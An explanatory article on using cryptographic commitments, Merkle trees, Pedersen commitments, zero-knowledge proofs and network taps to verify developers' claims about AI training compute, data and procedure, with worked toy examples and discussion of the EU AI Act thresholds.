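# Cryptographic commitments and trusted setup in verifying claims about AI training and compute

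## Claims about AI training and what a verification ledger records

Cryptographic verification of AI training is a set of methods for checking a developer's claims about how it trained an AI model without revealing the model, its data or its code. The developer publishes short numerical fingerprints of its records during training and later proves statements about those records to an outside party. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, these methods exist only as designs and small prototypes.

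Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, each computed from a batch of data. The trainer (the "prover" in cryptography) runs this process and makes claims about it. The verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or another state, checks those claims. Some of the cryptographic tools need public parameters, and creating them produces a secret number that anyone who kept it could use to cheat unnoticed. A trusted setup is a procedure that creates these parameters and then destroys the secret.

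### What a trainer may have to prove

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, preprint, June 2026) sorts the claims that governance depends on into three kinds: the compute a training run used, the data it used and the procedure the trainer followed. Agreements between states also depend on a fourth kind of claim, that no other run took place.

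Compute here means the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, where each addition or multiplication counts as one operation. The total is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of training examples. For this reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as a convenient single measure, though an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 chips.

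In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya argues that total FLOP reveals little about compliance with the rules rival states might want, such as a ban on deploying models that have not passed agreed tests. Cankaya would instead capture evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model, and asks readers whether this is too ambitious. It may well be, and laws already use compute totals even though they are coarse.

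Claims about data can be positive (this file was in the dataset) or negative (nothing from this list was). Negative claims are harder to prove because they concern every item in the dataset. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a statistical substitute, in which the trainer uses a random sample to prove that a public classifier flags less than an agreed fraction of the dataset.

Claims about procedure cover the model's architecture, the order of the steps and the phases of training. A trainer might claim, for example, that the run included no reinforcement learning (training by reward). A trainer can prove such claims at very different levels of detail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that each update was computed correctly from proofs of some property of the training, such as that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picked. The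 work needed to prove a score does not depend on the number of training steps. But a verifier learns little from a score about how the model was trained.

The remaining problem is undeclared training. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, as MIRI's *Summary* of mechanisms for verifying international agreements points out, so a state that claims only to be running models needs some way to show it. MIRI's options include logging chip activity, re-running part of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and telling training from other work by its power draw and network traffic. A cheater could respond by spreading a run over many small data centres. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* looks for a property that ordinary use of a model naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks, so that a data centre could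 prove the absence of training without disclosing its workloads. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data, compute workloads and the training process itself as unsolved problems.

### Why the trainer will not show everything, and why its word is not enough

Giving the verifier the data, code and weights would be the simplest check, but it would expose trade secrets in the data and architecture and let the verifier copy the model. This objection is stronger between states. Cankaya assumes, as a worst case, that the verifier is a government working with its domestic companies and trying to steal the trainer's weights, code and data. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even basic facts such as the location and capacity of computing sites could leak strategically sensitive information.

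The verifier has its own reasons for refusing to accept a bare statement, because a trainer that hides a large run gains an advantage over everyone who kept to the limit, and outsiders cannot reliably see what happens inside a data centre. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the position of two states without verification to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual restraint but neither can risk going first. They credit new methods for checking missiles late in the Cold War with making the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces possible. However, states can sign a treaty without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any verification regime, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as the exception to their view that credible commitments usually rest on one.

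### The law in late 2026

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

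The European figure is the provider's own estimate. The Commission's non-binding guidelines ask the provider to estimate its compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the number to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider monitors its own usage. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, includes the duty to notify and a power for the Commission to designate a model that it was not notified about. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. An honest provider could therefore estimate a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

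Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), notes that an inaccurate answer to a request can itself lead to a fine, and that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change these powers. The Commission nevertheless says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Its capacity to do more may be limited. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually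 Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work ahead.

The Commission can now punish false declarations, but it is less able to detect them. Access to a finished model lets officials test what the model can do, but not determine how many operations were used to train it. For that they need the company's logs, and a company that wanted to mislead them would have had months to prepare false ones. Dated commitments would prevent the company from falsifying logs after the run, because the logs would have to match what it had published during the run.

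### The tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 256 bits, whether the input is a sentence or a 405-billion-weight model of roughly 810 gigabytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an unpredictable input.

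A digital signature ties a message to its sender. The sender signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't show that the message is true, but the signer cannot later deny having signed it.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data so that its owner can later reveal the data or prove things about it. A bare hash does not reliably hide data that has few possible values. If a trainer published the hash of its compute total to two significant figures, anyone could hash all ninety possible values for each power of ten and see which one matched. A commitment therefore mixes in a random number that the trainer keeps secret. It should be hiding (outsiders learn nothing about the data) and binding (the trainer cannot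 open it to different data).

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving claims about language-model training, uses the standard form, in which the trainer convinces the auditor that it knows a hidden witness w that satisfies a relation R with a public statement x. For a claim about compute, x could be a commitment and a limit on FLOP, and w the full log of the run. R would then require that the log is the one inside the commitment and that its operations total no more than the limit. The auditor does not repeat the computation. Soundness means a false statement passes only with a stated small probability.

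The ledger is the dated, append-only record on which the trainer publishes its commitments and proofs. Append-only means that the operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. A regulator could run the ledger, or a group of states. The data itself stays with the trainer. A ledger modelled on the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would divide the material roughly like this:

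| Stage | On the ledger | Kept by the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | One hash covering the training specification, dataset, starting weights and declared limits; the limits also in readable form | Specification, dataset, weights |
| During the run | Hashes of intermediate results at each step; hashes of network traffic from an outside observer | The results themselves, stored copies of the weights |
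| After a challenge | The verifier's question and the trainer's proof | The values behind the proof |

### One declaration, from publication to verdict

Suppose a trainer plans a large run under an agreement that caps training compute. On 1 March it signs and publishes a declaration that the run will use at most 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and no reinforcement learning, and that a public classifier flags less than 0.1 percent of the dataset as dangerous biology. It also publishes the hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights, but at this point the declaration is only a promise.

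The verifier then picks some dataset entries at random, and the trainer must run one real training step on exactly those entries and prove that the step followed the specification. Because the choice comes after publication, the trainer could not have prepared the step in advance. At every step of the run that follows, the trainer's machines add hashes of intermediate results to the ledger, and a device that the verifier installed on the network cables adds hashes of the traffic between machines.

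The verifier closes a section of the ledger to new entries and only then names a training step and a layer of the model to check. The trainer loads the weights it stored at that step, repeats the computation, and generates a zero-knowledge proof that the committed data, weights and procedure lead to the hashes already on the ledger. The proof also includes a running total of FLOP, which must not exceed the declared limit.

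If the proof passes, the verifier accepts the step and gains some confidence in the steps it did not pick, because the trainer could not know which step it would have to prove. A failed proof is harder to interpret because, as Cankaya points out, a mismatch does not show its cause, which may be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The checks deter nobody if the trainer can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand how an inquiry will proceed, how much more the trainer must disclose at each stage, and how to treat a refusal to answer.

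Nobody has carried out this procedure on a frontier run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They have set performance targets for their system but have not yet measured its performance.

### Three questions about an entry

Whether the entry is fixed depends on the commitment scheme. If the trainer could answer the May challenge by opening its March entry to a different, cleaner dataset, the date on the ledger would not show which dataset the trainer had committed to in March. Ordinary hash-based commitments prevent this as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Some other schemes prevent it only if nobody knows a trapdoor, a secret number behind their public parameters.

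A trainer can make a perfectly binding commitment to a false entry, such as the log of a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put an outside observer on the network because a trainer that produces all the commitments itself can invent a consistent set. The observer helps only with the machines it is attached to, and a secret run in an unlisted building leaves no entry to challenge. Detecting such a run depends on inspectors and an accurate count of chips.

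Even when an entry is fixed and true, other people may be shown a different one. The ledger's operator might show one history to a regulator in Brussels and another to a regulator in Washington, each complete and correctly signed, because a colluding trainer can sign both. Neither regulator could detect this from its own copy, so they would have to compare copies over a channel that the operator does not control.

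## How a commitment hides a value and fixes it

To commit to a content m, the trainer picks a random number r and publishes C = commit(m, r). To open the commitment later, the trainer reveals m and r, and the verifier recomputes C and compares the result with the ledger. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares this to handing over a padlocked box and, later, its key. Hiding and binding each have a perfect form, which holds against unlimited computing power, and a computational form, which holds only against realistic amounts.

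### Perfect and computational security

A scheme is perfectly hiding if commitments to any two contents have exactly the same probability distribution when r is random. Someone who sees C then learns nothing about m, however long they compute. In a computationally hiding scheme, the two distributions may differ completely, but no efficient program can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the security parameter ℓ, roughly the length of the numbers involved. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(ℓ) once ℓ is large enough.

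A scheme is perfectly binding if no value C has valid openings to two different contents. In a computationally binding scheme, such openings may exist, but any efficient program has only a negligible probability of finding them.

Damgård and Nielsen warn that these definitions describe what happens as ℓ grows. A problem that is hard in this sense can still be easy at the size an application uses, so whoever sets up a ledger must also check the best known attacks on numbers of that length.

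No scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Suppose a scheme is perfectly hiding, and let C be a commitment to 0 made with the random number r. Then there must be another number r′ that makes C a commitment to 1. If there were none, a verifier with unlimited time could try every r′, find that none works and conclude that C does not contain 1, which contradicts perfect hiding. But a trainer with unlimited time can find r′ by the same search and open C as 1, so the scheme is not perfectly binding.

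According to Damgård and Nielsen, the argument covers every protocol between two parties who each see everything the other sends. Noisy channels and protocols with many players can get around it, but quantum communication alone cannot. On a public ledger everyone sees everything, so hiding, binding or both must depend on limits to computing power. If hiding breaks in 2040, anyone can read the records of 2026, whereas a break in binding helps only a trainer that still has commitments to open.

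### Salted hashes

The simplest commitment is C = H(r ‖ m), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, r is a "salt" of 256 random bits, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

Without the salt, anyone could find a compute total rounded to two significant figures by hashing at most ninety guesses for each power of ten. Using more digits would help very little. Six significant figures leave 900,000 candidates per power of ten, which an ordinary laptop can hash in about a second. Even an exact total, which has 26 digits for a run just above 10^25 FLOP, depends largely on a few design choices, such as the number of layers, their width, the batch size and the number of steps. A competitor who considers a hundred values plausible for each of those four has 100 million totals to test. Identical contents also have identical unsalted hashes, so outsiders could see that two runs used the same dataset,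 and anyone with a copy of a public dataset could confirm that a trainer had used it.

The salt has to be long. With a salt of only 20 bits, a guesser who knows the power of ten needs about 94 million hashes to cover ninety totals, which is still easy. With 256 bits, the search is infeasible. The trainer must also keep the salt as carefully as the data, because the commitment can't be opened without the salt. In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives only signed hashes, so the trainer must store the evidence behind them.

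A salted hash hides a value and fixes it only against someone with limited computing power. There are 2^257 strings of 257 bits and only 2^256 possible SHA-256 outputs, so some strings must share a hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) uses this as an example of a fact that anyone can prove without knowing a colliding pair. Finding a pair by brute force would take about 2^128 hashes, and nobody has published such a pair. Hiding needs a further assumption, because a function could still reveal part of its input even if nobody could find a collision. Cryptographers usually treat the hash as a random function, an idealisation they have so far found no reason to drop for SHA-256.

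### Merkle trees

If the trainer hashes its dataset as one long string, it cannot prove anything about one file without handing over all the others, since the verifier needs the entire string to recompute the hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the files separately and then combining the hashes in pairs. For four files X0 to X3 with salts r0 to r3, the trainer computes:

- four leaves: L0 = H(0 ‖ r0 ‖ X0), L1 = H(1 ‖ r1 ‖ X1), L2 = H(2 ‖ r2 ‖ X2), L3 = H(3 ‖ r3 ‖ X3)
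- two inner nodes: N01 = H(L0 ‖ L1) and N23 = H(L2 ‖ L3)
- the root: R = H(N01 ‖ N23)

Only R goes on the ledger. If the verifier asks for X2, the trainer sends X2, its salt r2 and the path (L3 and N01). The verifier computes L2 from X2 and r2, then N23 from L2 and L3, then the root from N01 and N23, and checks that the root equals R. A trainer that swapped X2 for a cleaner file would get a different L2, N23 and root, unless it had found a collision.

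The path exposes L3, the hash of a neighbouring file, so each leaf has its own salt. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol in which a committee replays parts of a training run, numbers its leaves in the same way but adds no salts. It doesn't need them because the data behind its roots is public. The numbers fix the order of the items, so the trainer cannot present the second file as the third. Implementations should also mark leaves and inner nodes differently, or someone could pass off the string L2 ‖ L3 as a file.

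Doubling the number of items adds one hash to the path. With one leaf for each of Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights, a path has 39 hashes and takes 1,248 bytes. Leaves of one megabyte would shorten the path to 20 hashes, but opening a leaf would then reveal about 500,000 weights. The items can be anything the trainer stores. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, uses one root to cover all the checkpoints (saved states of the model) from one pass through the data.

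A trainer can also hash several roots together. The pre-training commitment that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose is H(H(specification) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w0)), where w0 stands for the starting weights. Checking one batch later then needs only the path for that batch. The formula contains no salt, but if the trainer publishes only the combined hash, the random starting weights serve as one, as long as nobody can guess the seed that produced them. However, the paper's overview diagram shows the hashes of the three parts separately on the ledger, which would let a competitor test guesses at the specification. Adding a 32-byte salt to each part would prevent this.

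### The Pedersen commitment

Nobody can compute the hash of a sum from the hashes of the two numbers being added. *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) describes a type of commitment that does allow this, so commitments to two numbers can be combined into a commitment to their sum. Pedersen presented it in 1991 as part of a method for splitting a secret among several people so that each can check their share without talking to the others.

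The scheme uses two large primes p and q, where q divides p − 1. Among the numbers modulo p there is exactly one subgroup of q elements, a set that multiplication never leaves. Every element of it except 1 is a generator, which means that its powers run through the whole subgroup. With two generators g and h, the commitment to m is

C = g^m h^r mod p,

where m is a number from 0 to q − 1 and the trainer draws r at random from the same range.

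A toy case with p = 23 and q = 11 can be checked by hand. The subgroup is {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16, 18}, and the generators are g = 2 and h = 13. To commit to m = 5 with r = 3, the trainer computes 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23, and 13^3 = 2197, which is 12. Their product is 108, so C = 16.

Someone who sees only the 16 can try to work backwards. For every possible content there is exactly one r that produces it:

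| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Since the trainer chose r at random, each of the eleven possible contents was equally likely to produce the 16. The same holds in a group of any size. As r runs from 0 to q − 1, h^r takes every value in the subgroup once, and multiplying by g^m only changes the order. C is therefore uniformly distributed whatever m is, so it hides m perfectly. This protects even a compute total with ninety possible values. The random factor h^r is as important here as the salt is in a hash, because without it anyone could test guesses against g^m, as they could with an unsalted hash.

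The table also contains ten false openings of the trainer's commitment, as the impossibility proof says it must. Binding depends on nobody being able to find them. Suppose a trainer has two openings of the same C, so that g^m h^r = g^m′ h^r′ with m ≠ m′. Write h as g^x, where x is the logarithm of h to the base g. Comparing exponents gives m + xr = m′ + xr′ modulo q, and therefore

x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r) mod q.

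In the toy group, the openings (5, 3) and (8, 1) give x = (5 − 8) / (1 − 3) = 3/2. Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, so x = 18 = 7, and indeed 2^7 = 128 = 13 modulo 23. Anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can compute x like this, so nobody can do it as long as computing x is infeasible and nobody already knows x. A person who knows x can open commitments in two ways at will.

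This makes the choice of g and h important. Pedersen leaves it to a trusted centre or to the participants, who would flip coins together. In schemes of this type, Damgård and Nielsen let the receiver generate the parameters, because the committer would gain from knowing their secret. That works between two parties, but on a ledger every other verifier would have to trust the verifier who chose them. *SoK*, a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, describes a simpler method. Everyone agrees on a public constant c and computes g = H(c ‖ 0) and h = H(c ‖ 1), where H is a hash function whose outputs are elements of the group. The logarithm x still exists, but nobody learns it by computing g and h this way. KZG commitments, which are common in compact proof systems, cannot use this method because their parameters can only be generated from a secret.

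### Group sizes

In the toy group, anyone can find x = 7 by trying a few exponents. The best general method for a group of q elements takes about √q steps, so q must be about 2^(2λ) for an attack to take 2^λ steps. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a system for proving training steps of neural networks, follows this rule.

Pedersen suggested choosing p only slightly longer than q, so that a commitment would be hardly longer than its content. That is no longer safe because there are now faster methods of computing x from numbers modulo a prime, and p needs about 3,072 bits for the usual security level of 2^128. Most systems have moved to elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for combining any two. Pedersen's formula works unchanged on them, and commitments are much shorter. Several of the proof systems that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measures use the curves BN254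 and BLS12-381. On both, q is a prime of 77 digits. Computing x by the general method would take about 2^127 steps, or about five trillion years at 10^18 steps a second, although BN254 has extra structure that makes it somewhat weaker.

### From single numbers to tensors

A model's weights come in tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. To commit to a tensor with entries S1 to Sd, Sun and colleagues use one generator for each entry:

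C = h^r · g1^S1 · g2^S2 · … · gd^Sd

In the toy group, with 3 as a second generator, the pair (5, 4) and r = 3 give 9 × 12 × 12 = 1,296, which is 8 modulo 23. The result is a single group element, no matter how long the tensor is. The trainer first has to convert the weights to whole numbers, and nobody can be allowed to know a relation among any of the generators.

The work of committing to a tensor grows in proportion to the number of entries, and so does the list of generators, which for 405 billion weights would take up about 19 terabytes on BLS12-381. Sun and colleagues therefore use Hyrax, a variant that needs no trusted setup and whose commitments grow only with the square root of the number of entries. The trainer arranges the tensor as a square and commits to each row with the same set of generators. For 405 billion weights, this gives about 640,000 row commitments, which take up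 about 31 megabytes.

### Choosing between them

| | Salted hash or Merkle root | Pedersen commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes | 32 bytes on BN254, 48 on BLS12-381 |
| Hiding | Computational | Perfect |
| Binding holds if | nobody can find a hash collision | nobody can find relations among the generators |
| Accepts | Any file | Whole numbers modulo q |
| Showing one item out of many | A short path | A separate proof |
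| Arithmetic on hidden values | None | Sums and equality |
| Against a large quantum computer | Probably still secure | Binding fails, hiding survives |

For large data, the main difference is how long the commitment takes to compute. A processor core with built-in SHA instructions hashes one to two gigabytes a second, so it can hash the 810 gigabytes of a 405-billion-weight model in about 7 to 14 minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists reported times of 156 to 554 seconds for Hyrax-type commitments to models of 3 to 13 billion weights, on one data-centre GPU. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, 405 billion would take nearly five hours on the same GPU. A trainer could do that once, and a large cluster could share the work, but training produces new weights and far more intermediate results at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hashing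 six tensors per layer at every step would add 0.5 to 1.5 percent to the cost of a run of this size. Their estimate assumes an optimised program that they have not yet built.

Hashing loses some of its advantage when the trainer has to prove statements about the committed numbers in zero knowledge, because hash-based proof systems first encode the data and then produce longer proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* compares elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments on one block (a repeated unit) of a language model. The hash-based scheme increased the proof size from under 1 megabyte to 6.56 megabytes, but it reduced proving time from about 14 seconds to 9.3 and verification time from about 6 seconds to 2.4. The two versions also used different number systems for their arithmetic, so the commitment scheme alone may not account for these differences.

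Merkle roots are better for weights, datasets and checkpoints, where the verifier wants to look at a few items out of billions. Pedersen commitments suit a short list of numbers, such as twelve monthly compute totals. On BLS12-381, the twelve commitments take 576 bytes and a computer produces them in a fraction of a second. A verifier can check the sum of the totals without seeing the total for any single month.

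Pedersen commitments also make it easy to prove that two entries contain the same number. Suppose a trainer has given two regulators separate commitments to its total, using random numbers r and r′. It reveals only the difference r − r′, and anyone can check that the first commitment equals the second times h^(r − r′). In the toy group, the first commitment to 5, with r = 3, is 16, and a second, with r′ = 8, is 18. The difference 3 − 8 is 6 modulo 11, and 18 × 13^6 is 16 modulo 23, which matches the first commitment. Pedersen points out that the difference contains no information about the number, so each regulator can confirm that the other received the same total without learning what it is.

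## Committing to a training run and checking samples of it

A fixed record helps only if the verifier can compare it with what the chips did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed firmware that would interrupt each chip at random moments and hash the part of the model's weights in its memory. The trainer would keep a training transcript (the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints), and for every hash that an inspector found on a chip, it would have to produce the transcript that led to those weights. The two sides would then re-run a few segments between checkpoints on a cluster that both trust. This spot check comes from an older method called Proof-of-Learning, which other researchers had already fooled with forged transcripts. Forgery is harder to rule out in Shavit's setting, because the trainer knows its true transcript and may spend more on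 a forgery than the original run cost. The paper left a reliable check as an open question, but suggested as a partial remedy that the trainer commit to its settings and data before the run, when there are no weights yet to fit a false transcript to.

Also in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a statistical test called proof-of-training-data. A language model temporarily overfits to the examples it has just seen, so a verifier can test whether the model shows this effect for the data the trainer says it used at that point in training. The test is fairly fast, but it can only confirm declared data, because the declared examples would still leave their trace if the trainer mixed in others. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own, competing method and found that it could not reliably detect added data. This is a serious gap for a verifier looking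 for hidden data on dangerous biology.

### Tying the commitment to a real computation

In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer itself reruns the sampled parts of the training run and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every input. It would need to be extended to cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each input), reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres.

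Before training, the trainer hashes a private specification that lists every operation in a training step, the number formats, the random seed, the rule for drawing batches and the order in which the chips add numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum, because it rounds along the way. In the 32-bit format that GPUs use for running sums, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, whereas adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order their threads finish. If the trainer repeated a step, a few last digits would change, and the hashes would be completely different. The trainer therefore has to force a fixed order, which slows training. On eight H100 GPUs training a Llama model with 7 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens (word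 pieces) and 8.2 percent for sequences of 8,192.

At this point the published hash might still describe a procedure that the trainer never intends to run. To address this, the first challenge requires the trainer to run one real training step on entries the verifier picked. The trainer then produces a genesis proof that covers the whole step, including computing the gradients (which show how each weight should change) and updating the weights. The proof shows that each example sits at its claimed position under the dataset's Merkle root, that every operation followed the specification, and that the new weights are the first link in the ledger's chain of hashes.

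The proof comes from a zkVM, a virtual machine that proves that a program ran correctly on hidden inputs. By the paper's estimate, the proof would cost about $1,000 with a reduced batch of, say, 128 examples. The verifier then knows that the trainer has working code for the declared procedure, but not whether the trainer keeps using it.

### Six Merkle roots per layer

At every step of the run, the trainer computes a Merkle root for each of six tensors in every layer of the model. These are the layer's input and output, and the queries, keys, values and result of attention, the part of the layer that relates tokens to one another. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights has 126 layers, so each step produces 756 roots, or about 24 kilobytes if each root is 32 bytes. The tensors themselves take up about 35 gigabytes for a slice of 2,048 tokens.

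The roots form a chain in which each layer's output root must equal the next layer's input root, and the weights after a step must follow from the weights before it and the gradient. A trainer that falsifies one value therefore has to break the declared arithmetic somewhere, and a challenge at that place will expose it. However, the trainer cannot hash the intermediate attention scores, because GPUs discard them without writing them to main memory, so a challenge has to recompute a larger block of work for each sampled value.

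A root is useful in a challenge only if the trainer can still produce the values behind it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest storing the weights from the most recent 100 steps. At 810 gigabytes per step, this takes 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster of this size. But that covers only the weights. Adam, a common rule for updating weights, keeps two further numbers for each weight, which at 32 bits each would add about 3.2 terabytes per step. The paper also assumes that a step takes about one second, so 100 steps cover less than two minutes of training, and the verifier would have to send challenges almost continuously.

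Keeping the weights from all steps of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The alternative is to store occasional checkpoints and replay the run from the nearest one, which again works only if training is exactly repeatable. In either case, the verifier has to treat a missing value as a failed check. If it picked another sample instead, the trainer could withhold files that would fail the check and claim to have lost them.

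### The network tap

All of these hashes come from the trainer. A trainer could declare a run of 10^24 FLOP and carry it out honestly on a tenth of its cluster while the other machines train a much larger, forbidden model. The ledger would be consistent, and every spot check would pass because the declared run took place.

The outside observer that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put on the network would expose this. It is a network tap, a passive device on the cables between servers that hashes the passing traffic into its own Merkle tree. In the example, the tap would record the forbidden model's traffic, and no declared step would account for it. The trainer can account for the honest traffic because the run is exactly repeatable, so a replay can reproduce the same traffic and show that it matches the tap's root.

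The tap doesn't capture traffic inside a server, where several GPUs exchange data over their own fast links. It also records bytes, while the trainer commits to tensors, and the software that sends tensors across the network has no stable, documented format for converting between the two. Commercial taps exist, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list building an open, formally verified device that can hash more than 400 gigabits per second as an unsolved problem.

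Both the trainer and the verifier need to be able to inspect such a device. Because it reads the raw training traffic, a trainer that fears theft of its model will want to be sure that only hashes leave the device. The verifier needs to know that the trainer hasn't tampered with it. In the interim, the paper proposes using programmable network cards that sign their own reports, but these are more vulnerable to manipulated firmware. The security analysis assumes that the tap reports accurately and does not cover a tap rigged to help the trainer.

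### A challenge and the reply

Once the verifier has frozen a section of the ledger, it names a step, a tensor and some random entries in that tensor. Suppose a tiny model runs on two servers. Server 1 multiplies the input (1, 2) by the weights (3, 4) and gets 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. It then sets negative results to zero, which leaves 11 unchanged, and sends 11 to server 2.

To answer a challenge about the value 11, the trainer repeats the step and passes the input, the weights, the 11 and their Merkle paths to the zkVM. The program in the zkVM checks each path against the roots on the ledger, recomputes the 11, and checks that it appears at the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

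Suppose the trainer had secretly used the weights (3, 5). Server 1 would have computed and sent 13. The trainer could still publish a root for a tensor that contains 11, and this root would agree with the declared weights and data. This false record would have passed without the tap, but the tap's tree contains 13.

The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and sees none of the numbers. To keep such proofs practical to compute, the trainer's trees use Poseidon, a hash function that takes about 75 constraints (the elementary equations of a proof) per call, versus about 7,500 for SHA-256. The tap uses SHA-256 because ordinary hardware can't compute Poseidon at network speed.

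Even so, the zkVM can check only a sample of the entries. Checking every entry of every matrix multiplication in one step of a 405-billion-weight model would take about 5.5 × 10^18 constraints, which would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about 170 years at the speed the paper assumes. Freivalds' algorithm, a classical shortcut, multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results, but it fails with rounded numbers because the two sides differ slightly even when the GPU made no mistake. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduce the work to about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints by sampling 4,605 entries from most multiplications and 500 from each attention block. They estimate that this would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours and cost $14,000.

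That estimate is for a slice of 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1's batches grew to about 16 million tokens, and each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over the whole batch. Proving a complete update would therefore take far more work, unless the verifier also samples the slices.

### How likely a false record is to pass

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues bound the probability that a false record passes by adding up the probabilities of the ways it could pass. In the table, T is the number of steps in the run and N is the number of matrix multiplications in a layer. The verifier checks k steps, l layers in each step and e entries in each operation. The trainer has falsified a fraction a of the steps, a fraction b of the layers in a falsified step, and a fraction c of the entries in a falsified operation.

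| Source of error | Term | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | T · ε(bind) | The trainer opens a root to different values |
| Sampling within a step | k · [(1 − b)^l + l · N · (1 − c)^e] | The verifier checks a falsified step but misses the falsified layers or entries |
| Sampling of steps | (1 − a)^k | The verifier picks only honest steps |
| Proof soundness | (1 + k) · ε(proof) | The zkVM's proof system accepts a false statement |
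| Order of commitment and challenge | ε(guess) + ε(swap) | The trainer predicts the challenge, or the verifier changes it afterwards |

Two very small terms for the random number generator and the verifier's signature complete the sum.

The binding term is negligible as long as nobody can find hash collisions. The proof soundness term covers one proof for each sampled step plus the genesis proof, and its size depends on the zkVM. The last row of the table comes from the verifier's own commitment to a secret random seed, which it makes before training starts and opens only after the record is frozen. The seed then determines which steps, layers and entries the trainer has to prove. Because the commitment hides the seed, the trainer cannot deliberately place its false steps outside the sample. The commitment is also binding, so the verifier cannot change the seed later to get a sample that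 suits it.

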